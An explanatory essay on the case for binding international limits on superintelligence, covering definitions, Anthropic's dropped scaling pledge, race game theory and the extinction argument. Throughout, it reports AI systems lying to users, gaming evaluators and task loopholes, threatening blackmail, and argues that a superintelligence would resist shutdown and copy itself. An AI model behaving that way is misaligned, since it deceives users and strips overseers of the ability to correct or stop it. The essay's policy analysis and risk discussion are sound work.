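# The case for binding international limits on AI under different views of timelines and risk

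## What would be limited, and what advocates disagree about

Binding international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are legal obligations between states to restrict how AI is developed or used. No treaty yet limits the capability of the AI systems that a state may build or let its companies build. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners have asked for limits, usually to stop or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

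Advocates of binding limits disagree about both timelines and risk. Some expect superintelligence within a few years, while others decline to put a date on it. Some are close to certain that it would escape human control, while others consider that only a serious possibility. Another group wants limits because of autonomous weapons or mass unemployment, which would still worry them if engineers solved the problem of control. Yet their demands look alike. This could mean that the case for limits holds under many different premises, or that the demands are vague enough for people to sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Determining which is true requires looking at exactly what they would limit.

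### The basic terms

Advocates do not define "superintelligence" consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025 from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's web version of the launch announcement, wrote "most" where the letter has "essentially all". A campaign can proceed despite that difference, but a treaty would need a single definition. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, adds other conditions. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, describes systems that are fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's national security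 institutions. An AI that outthought everybody but acted only when asked would meet the institute's definition but not Miotti's. By defining superintelligence this way, Miotti also assumes some of what an argument about losing control should establish.

Loss of control has two widely used definitions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents both definitions. Suppose a company's AI agent ignores an order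 to stop and runs for another hour before an engineer cuts the power. That hour plausibly counts as loss of control under the European definition, but it does not under the report's, because there was a quick and obvious way to regain control. Advocates of a treaty usually use the stricter definition, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

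For that stricter scenario to occur, Bengio and colleagues say, AI systems must be capable of undermining control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed with the access and permissions to cause harm. A critic can deny any one of these conditions, so two people who both say they "don't believe in" loss of control may have different reasons.

The propensity usually comes from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Developers train a model on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can learn the wrong lesson. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made models better at convincing the evaluators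 that an answer was correct, without making the answers correct more often. A misaligned system can still be under human control. A chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them was misaligned, since nobody wanted that output, but its owner could still switch it off. Loss of control can also occur without an accident in training, because a person could instruct an obedient system to evade its controls.

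Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, in this case superintelligence. In *The AI Ban We Need*, Miotti (2025) wrote that many experts expected it within five years at the current pace. Hardin's announcement gave an estimate of less than ten years. Both estimates come from campaigners for a ban.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier to measure. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. An inspector can in principle work out the total from the chips used and how long they ran, before anybody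 knows what the model can do.

### Pledges, laws and treaties

Most existing arrangements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are voluntary, and a company can withdraw from them without breaking any law. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of such models, and found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models only if the companies consent, as a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, points out.

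A national law binds people and companies under its jurisdiction but creates no obligations between states. If Congress passed the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, American companies would have to obey it, but China would have no obligation to follow it. The RUSI commentary proposes that Britain first ban superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. States would have obligations to one another only at the second stage.

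Whether a limit is binding is separate from verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its members but has no inspectorate. A group of companies could open their data centres to one another's auditors under a promise with no legal force. Most advocates of an AI treaty want limits that are both binding and verified, and they need a separate argument for each.

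### Four kinds of limit

A prohibition on superintelligence bans an outcome. Under Miotti's proposal, every member state ensures that nobody develops superintelligence on its territory, and the members respond to attempts elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. How much this would restrict AI development in the meantime depends on one's timelines. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets a prohibition as affecting only projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, so anyone who thinks such projects are years away should expect hardly any effect for years. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a critic of the idea, replied that he could not see how existing research would proceed if developers first had to show that it was safe.

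A cap on training compute would bar anyone from training a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), whatever the model can do. The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, relies on a cap of this kind. Before the 2023 pause letter, OpenAI suggested a milder version, in which the most advanced developers would agree to limit how fast compute grows. Compute can be counted, but it is a proxy for capability, which is what people fear, and capability can change without a matching change in training compute. Bengio and colleagues found that by February 2026, improvements were coming increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it calculate for longer before it answers.

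Under a verified slowdown, states agree to develop AI more slowly, with checks, but do not prohibit it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the project's hope that companies in several countries would scale "slowly and safely towards superintelligence". The goal is still to build superintelligence. A prohibition with an exit condition, meaning a condition agreed in advance for relaxing or ending the limit, can look very similar, since it too may end with somebody building superintelligence. But if the parties cannot agree that the next step is safe, a prohibition keeps them where they are, whereas a slowdown may let them continue at the agreed pace.

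Red lines are narrower limits that prohibit specific uses or behaviours, whatever their benefits, without restricting AI's general capability. The best-developed example concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. People can support a ban on these weapons without holding any view about superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and United Nations officials at a New York forum that September urged states to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument in November, at the review conference of the existing convention on conventional weapons. The forum's sponsors included six governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Other advocates, including the signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, would prohibit several uses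 and behaviours at once.

The four can be combined. A treaty might prohibit superintelligence and cap compute to keep states well short of it. The cap could take effect only after a trigger, which is a capability or event that the parties have named beforehand.

### Three public demands

The first demand to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, who would use the time to write shared safety protocols overseen by independent experts. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It does not propose a treaty. Its signers, of whom the institute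 lists 31,810, worried about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as about losing control of civilisation. They cited human cloning and the engineering of inherited genes as research that society had already paused, but no general pause in AI training followed.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. The statement attracted such a strong list because it commits signers to a view about how much the risk matters but not to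 any policy. A signature is therefore poor evidence of support for binding limits.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* falls between the two. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and they attach two conditions for lifting it:

1. a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and
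2. "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions must hold, so a proof of safety that persuaded every scientist would not suffice if the public still refused. The second condition therefore gives weight to objections that have nothing to do with control. The signers do not explain who would judge whether a consensus exists or how anyone would measure buy-in. With the letter, the institute released an American poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, inferred that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, apparently by counting everyone outside the 5 per cent, but the poll does not support that figure.

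The signatories were an unusually mixed group that included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Mowshowitz counted about 32,000 signatures shortly after the launch, and the institute later counted more than 134,000.

The statement does not specify a treaty, state or enforcer, and its supporters interpret it in different ways. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said when he signed that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Miotti cites the statement as evidence of a political coalition for an international ban.

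### Where advocates and critics stand

Most of these people can be grouped by whether they think superintelligence is near, say within ten years, and how likely they think people are to lose control of it. Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would reveal the danger in time.

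The answers vary independently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has long held that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, yet he wrote in Time in March 2023 that nobody can calculate in advance "what happens when". Russell gives no date in his comment on the statement, and he takes the premise that the chance of extinction is significant from the developers. Bengio said in the same announcement that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, but the timeline is short enough to count as near.

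Critics' views on timelines and risk are harder to determine. Mowshowitz reports that Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, attacked the statement as a "Stop AI" letter and does not expect superintelligence soon. Krishnan may also reject the risk of losing control, but that is only an inference from his opposition. Semafor mentions unnamed accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. They could still think such a disaster is quite possible.

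| | Loss of control very likely | Loss of control uncertain | Loss of control rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence near | Andrea Miotti, campaigner for a treaty ban | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | No clear example; some accelerationists come close |
| Far off, or date unknown | Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI | Stuart Russell, textbook author | Sriram Krishnan, critic of the 2025 statement (in part by inference) |

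People close together in the table can still ask for different limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths to it is safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That places him near Miotti. Kokotajlo signed the call for a prohibition in October 2025 because he considered it basically common sense, and nine months later he and his colleagues published a plan for reaching superintelligence slowly.

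## Why the limits should be binding and international

Nearly all advocates of binding limits, whatever they think about timelines and risk, rely on the same argument about coordination. If superintelligence escaped human control, the damage would spread beyond the country that built it. A developer that holds back on its own reduces the danger only a little, because the others carry on, and it lets them take the lead. A developer that has promised to hold back is therefore likely to break its promise once rivals come close. A rule for all developers would remove that pressure, and because they work in more than one country, the rule has to be international.

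The case for binding international limits does not depend on when artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) will arrive. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay against racing, Tegmark wrote that the timing was irrelevant to his case, which required only that such AI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to control it. Some estimate of the risk is still necessary, however, because different estimates call for quite different treaties.

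### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The clearest example of an abandoned promise comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of AI capability with safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

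Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview that Futurism quotes.

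Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

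Only some of this supports a treaty. Inspectors would have as much trouble with ambiguous thresholds as Anthropic did. Anthropic also ended the pledge over competitive pressure that it only expected, writing that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The company is not a neutral witness, because it had a commercial interest in continuing development. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. Whichever account is right, the pledge lasted only as long as Anthropic wanted it to. The chief executive proposes changes to the policy and the board approves them after consulting a trust. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. States can leave treaties too, but they usually have to give notice.

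The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

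A national regulator could find out whether companies were keeping to a limit, at least in its own country. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulatory input. American regulation alone would still leave the United States in much the same position with China as Anthropic was in with its competitors.

### A game between two states

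Suppose two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. If both race, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If either state races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −1,000 instead. These numbers are invented, but they show at which values of *p* the incentives change.

If a state expects its rival to hold back, restraint is worth 60 and racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. Racing is therefore worth more whenever *p* is below 40/1,100, or about 3.6 per cent. If the state expects its rival to race, the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the state does, so it does better by racing too, which gets it 50 instead of 0 if the world survives.

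If the risk is below 3.6 per cent, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise does not help, because a state that believed its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own. The treaty therefore has to change the payoffs through enforcement. At a risk of 1 per cent, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 89, which is 29 more than it would get by holding back too. If inspectors would catch only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 58 to deter cheating, almost as much as the agreement is worth to each member.

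Above 3.6 per cent, a state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the problem is assuring each state that the other will hold back. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when *q* is greater than 50(1 − *p*)/(10 + 1,050*p*).

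| Risk of catastrophe from a race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 89 | 39.5 | −10 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 60 | 45 | −2.5 | −50 | 76% |
| 10% | 60 | −10 | −55 | −100 | 39% |
| 20% | 60 | −120 | −160 | −200 | 18% |

How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on what governments believe the risk to be, whatever the true risk is. Two governments that both put it at 20 per cent could rely on fairly crude inspection, but if both put it at 1 per cent, they would need penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. If one believes 20 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the second will want to cheat and the first has good reason to expect it, so the treaty still needs enforcement.

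The game assumes that a second race adds no danger to the first. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) shows how much the outcome depends on this assumption. His players choose whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1 but causes an expected damage of *r* to both players. If the damage from two projects adds up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does. With *r* at 3/4, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. With *r* at 3/2, neither player has a reason to start, even if the other already has.

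If the second project adds no further risk, the same value of 3/2 produces an assurance problem. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but each might as well enjoy one if the other's is going to burn the house down anyway. He suspects that people would end up in this absurd position only out of habit, after years of lighting smaller candles without a fire. He thinks AI probably falls somewhere between the two versions.

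### Whether a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and examine what would follow.

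One likely result of a race is war. An American project that was about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless would threaten the survival of the Chinese state, and a limited attack on data centres might look to China like the smaller risk. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no rival to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project of that size is hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Without good security, China could steal the research and erase the American lead, but good security would give China more reason to attack.

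The assumptions also make loss of control more dangerous and more likely. A system that could defeat other countries' armies would also threaten its owner if it stopped obeying. It could give one state a decisive lead only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, and the faster AI improved, the less time engineers would have to develop controls. Even an obedient system would give the few people who ran it enough power to overturn a democracy.

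Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a "trust dilemma", the same situation as in the upper range of the game. They assume that each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that a state racing alone gets 2 while its rival gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of its rival holding back is more than one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. These payoffs are invented, like those above, and a reader who thinks that racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint will not accept them.

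Another of their examples is more persuasive because it concedes more to the other side. In it, a government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers that equally bad. Given those beliefs, the government builds it. But if a treaty with inspections reduced the 20 per cent to 5, the same government would do better to hold back, without changing its priorities or putting humanity's interests before its own.

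All this applies only to people who think superintelligence would be decisive in war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives reasons to doubt that it would be. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and even a sophisticated attempt to disable every missile could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. If these doubts are right, states have less reason to race, and there is less reason to fear that a race would start a war.

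Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make a case that does not depend on the military assumption. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call AI development "a race to suicide". They argue that nobody is close to being able to use superintelligence for their own benefit, so a country racing alone has no prize to win. A government that understood this would keep a treaty for the same reason it avoids nuclear war. They concede that a government might be reckless enough to race if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think the evidence does not support those odds.

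Yudkowsky and Soares want enforcement because some leader may misjudge the risk. They propose that a coalition including the United States, China and Russia make clear that it regards any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives, and that it use force as a last resort. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement, but they assume that governments are rational and well informed.

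In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude that restraint can serve a government's own interest even if it is not nearly certain of disaster. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition. In their model, a state that races and wins faces a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the severity of that catastrophe is varied relative to the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. Above that, each would pause even if its rival raced, since in this model a state that pauses can still come first, and safely. If one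 state is well ahead, there may also be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard gambles on overtaking it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which rational players race even though they expect to lose by it. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the damage is shared while the prize goes only to the winner. Private liability of twice the damage eliminates the region. In this model, even badly frightened governments would need a treaty with penalties, whereas in the model of Roussel and colleagues, fear combined with trust can be enough. Neither model has been tested against how real governments make decisions about superintelligence.

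Roussel and colleagues think that fear is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. But Anthropic's description of the political climate in February 2026 suggests that concern about competitiveness had grown faster, at least in Washington.

### The breakout objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would not hold. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls the hope for one "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. He thinks "breakout", in which a state abandons or secretly violates the agreement and rushes to build superintelligence, would be too easy and too tempting.

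Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If countries had almost no warheads, or if the technology were changing quickly, one country could overwhelm the others with a crash programme. He thinks limits on AI would be unstable for the same reason.

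In the two-state game, Aschenbrenner is in effect disputing the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 500 instead of 100, a state gains by cheating whenever the risk is below about 29 per cent, up from 3.6. If being left behind has a payoff of −500 instead of 0, that threshold stays at 3.6 per cent, but at a 10 per cent risk a state must be 88 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, up from 39. One can therefore take the danger seriously, as Aschenbrenner does, and still expect the treaty to fail.

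Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a state gains nothing by cheating if it cannot control the superintelligence it builds. That persuades only those who share their view of the risk. A more general answer is that a state that breaks the limit still needs time to reach superintelligence. If a limit stops everyone two years short, and inspectors would take six months to detect a secret project, the other states have eighteen months to respond. If it stops everyone three months short, they have no time to respond. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strongest against limits that come late, and advocates can use it as a reason to agree on limits early. Every advance in AI before an agreement also makes the agreement harder to keep.

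Aschenbrenner's own plan faces a similar difficulty. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years and spend part of it on safety. They would seek an international agreement only once it was clear that they would win, offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for a non-proliferation regime. Until then, he acknowledges, the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". A government that would cheat on a treaty for fear of being left behind would feel the same fear when a rival pulled ahead.

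The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American national security think tank, objects that China favours international arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat and expects the rule of law to hold the United States to its obligations. If so, making the limits binding could put the United States at a disadvantage, because they would constrain it more than China. Verification could remove much of China's advantage, but only if inspectors could find a hidden project.

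### Mutual and unilateral pauses

Some critics object to a unilateral pause, which most advocates do not propose. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026 by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter proposes negotiating a mutual, enforceable pause with China, and the opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause unilaterally. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs, and the AI researcher David Krueger, who wants companies to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

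Some readers complained that this was a caricature. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 427* that there were good objections to a pause, including the possibility that China would refuse or cheat, but that the public debate had mostly failed to reach them. Roussel and colleagues give an example. After the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That would be true only if America observed the ban and China did not.

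Still, the critics' mistake is partly understandable. The 2025 statement does not ask for a treaty, and the Sanders and Casar bill and the first stage of the RUSI proposal would each impose a ban in only one country.

Most advocates have good reason to reject a unilateral pause by a leading state. In the two-state game, a state that holds back alone does worst, because it falls behind and is still exposed to the catastrophe. But holding back alone makes sense in the version of Conitzer's game where each project adds its own danger and that danger outweighs the benefit to whoever starts it.

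## If superintelligence is near and probably fatal

The most far-reaching demand, a worldwide prohibition, comes from people who think that superintelligence could arrive soon and would probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is losing control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The research leaders at their institute, MIRI, would put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, rely on much the same argument, which has five premises:

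1. Companies could soon build superintelligence with methods much like today's.
2. Those methods grow AI models through training, and nobody understands well how the resulting models work.
3. Developers therefore cannot reliably give a model the goals they intend.
4. People could not stop a superintelligence that had the wrong goals, and they would not get a second attempt.
5. One such system is enough, whoever builds it and wherever they are.

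If all five are true, only a prohibition in every country is enough, at least until somebody learns how to set a model's goals reliably. A company that discovered a dangerous goal in its model would not know how to replace it. A regulator that planned to correct mistakes afterwards would never get the chance, and a national ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

ControlAI also doubts that companies would stop themselves. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post written with Miotti, Bilge (2026) notes that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework. Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that makes these assessments.

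Browne thinks governments should be able to agree on a prohibition. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (RUSI, June 2026), he argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Miotti made the same argument that month, adding that states have no interest in their own developers building it either. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that winning the race would bring no benefit, this argument gives a government a reason to sign only if it already accepts the premises.

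### From training to extinction

The claim that developers grow models and understand them poorly is the least controversial. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. The book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 2*, calls the result "grown, not crafted". Researchers can sometimes find the numbers associated with a particular subject, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models.

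It is harder to show that a poorly understood model would have dangerous goals. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution, which Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Early humans ate healthily because they liked sweet and fatty food. Once people could make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat badly. Similarly, a model that is helpful today may have learned a goal that coincides with helpfulness only while its options are limited.

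In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum considers this the crux of the book and finds it "barely justified". The critic notes that people like ice cream but not jet fuel, and asks why training should produce bizarre preferences if evolution gave nearly all organisms normal ones like these. The critic also asks whether researchers would notice serious misalignment before a system could kill everyone.

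MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues in part that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans. That may be true, but training does not pick a goal at random. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) offers better support with a mathematical model in which catastrophes remain possible even though researchers can enforce strong guarantees about what a system values. One of its examples is a system that values both the number of meals it prepares and its customers' satisfaction.

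As an example with invented numbers, suppose a kitchen can prepare up to 100 meals, and satisfaction falls steadily from 10 to 0 as the number of meals rises from 0 to 100. A system values each meal at 1 and each point of satisfaction at 5. With no meals it scores 50, and each meal adds 1 to the score but subtracts 0.5 by lowering satisfaction. The system does best by preparing all 100 meals and leaving nobody satisfied. A test confirming that the system values satisfaction would miss this problem. The model is deliberately simple and is not expected to represent the real situation perfectly.

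Scher and colleagues cite more direct evidence. Users can easily get today's models to produce output that developers try to prevent, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. This shows that developers cannot fully determine how a model behaves. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the argument needs something stronger. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about whether it took power away from people, and examples of lying and cheating do not establish that.

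On this view, nobody could switch off a superintelligence with bad goals. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system would have a reason to resist being switched off. Browne contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or refuse to be shut down. He expects superintelligent systems to be able to do all three.

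The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like Miotti's definition, this assumes part of what the argument should establish. It also leaves open whether companies are close to building such a system. As evidence that they are, Miotti's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* cites Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. The essay quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. It also says the model marks an era in which AI systems are themselves threats, "not just humans". Mythos is good evidence of what AI can do but weaker evidence about its goals, because a model that breaks into a network when asked is doing what the person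 asking wants.

### Why now

Yudkowsky gives no date for superintelligence, but the demand for immediate action requires some reason to think the danger is close. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years. More recently, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that the hardest part of building AI smarter than humans was probably already done. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* that Wang's main evidence was the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

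In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) restate the book's argument as four claims: that developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques, that it would be misaligned, that it would overpower people, and that the first failure would be final. The case for a treaty needs two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must enact it now. They say the book argues for these "far less fully".

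Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues for acting early without knowing the date by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver does not know where the edge is, but gets closer every second and should brake. The comparison is persuasive if there is evidence that the cliff is fairly near. Without such evidence, the same argument would have justified stopping AI research at almost any point in its history.

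In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a September essay for Time, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti's reason for urgency is that better algorithms and smaller chips could make an agreement impossible to monitor within a few years.

### The premise that carries most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that developers cannot set a model's goals. If they could, a superintelligence might still be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it would not kill everyone against its developers' wishes. Advocates seem to rely on this claim more than on the intelligence gap between AI and humans alone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, but only six, from four speakers,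 in which the intelligence gap by itself makes AI uncontrollable.

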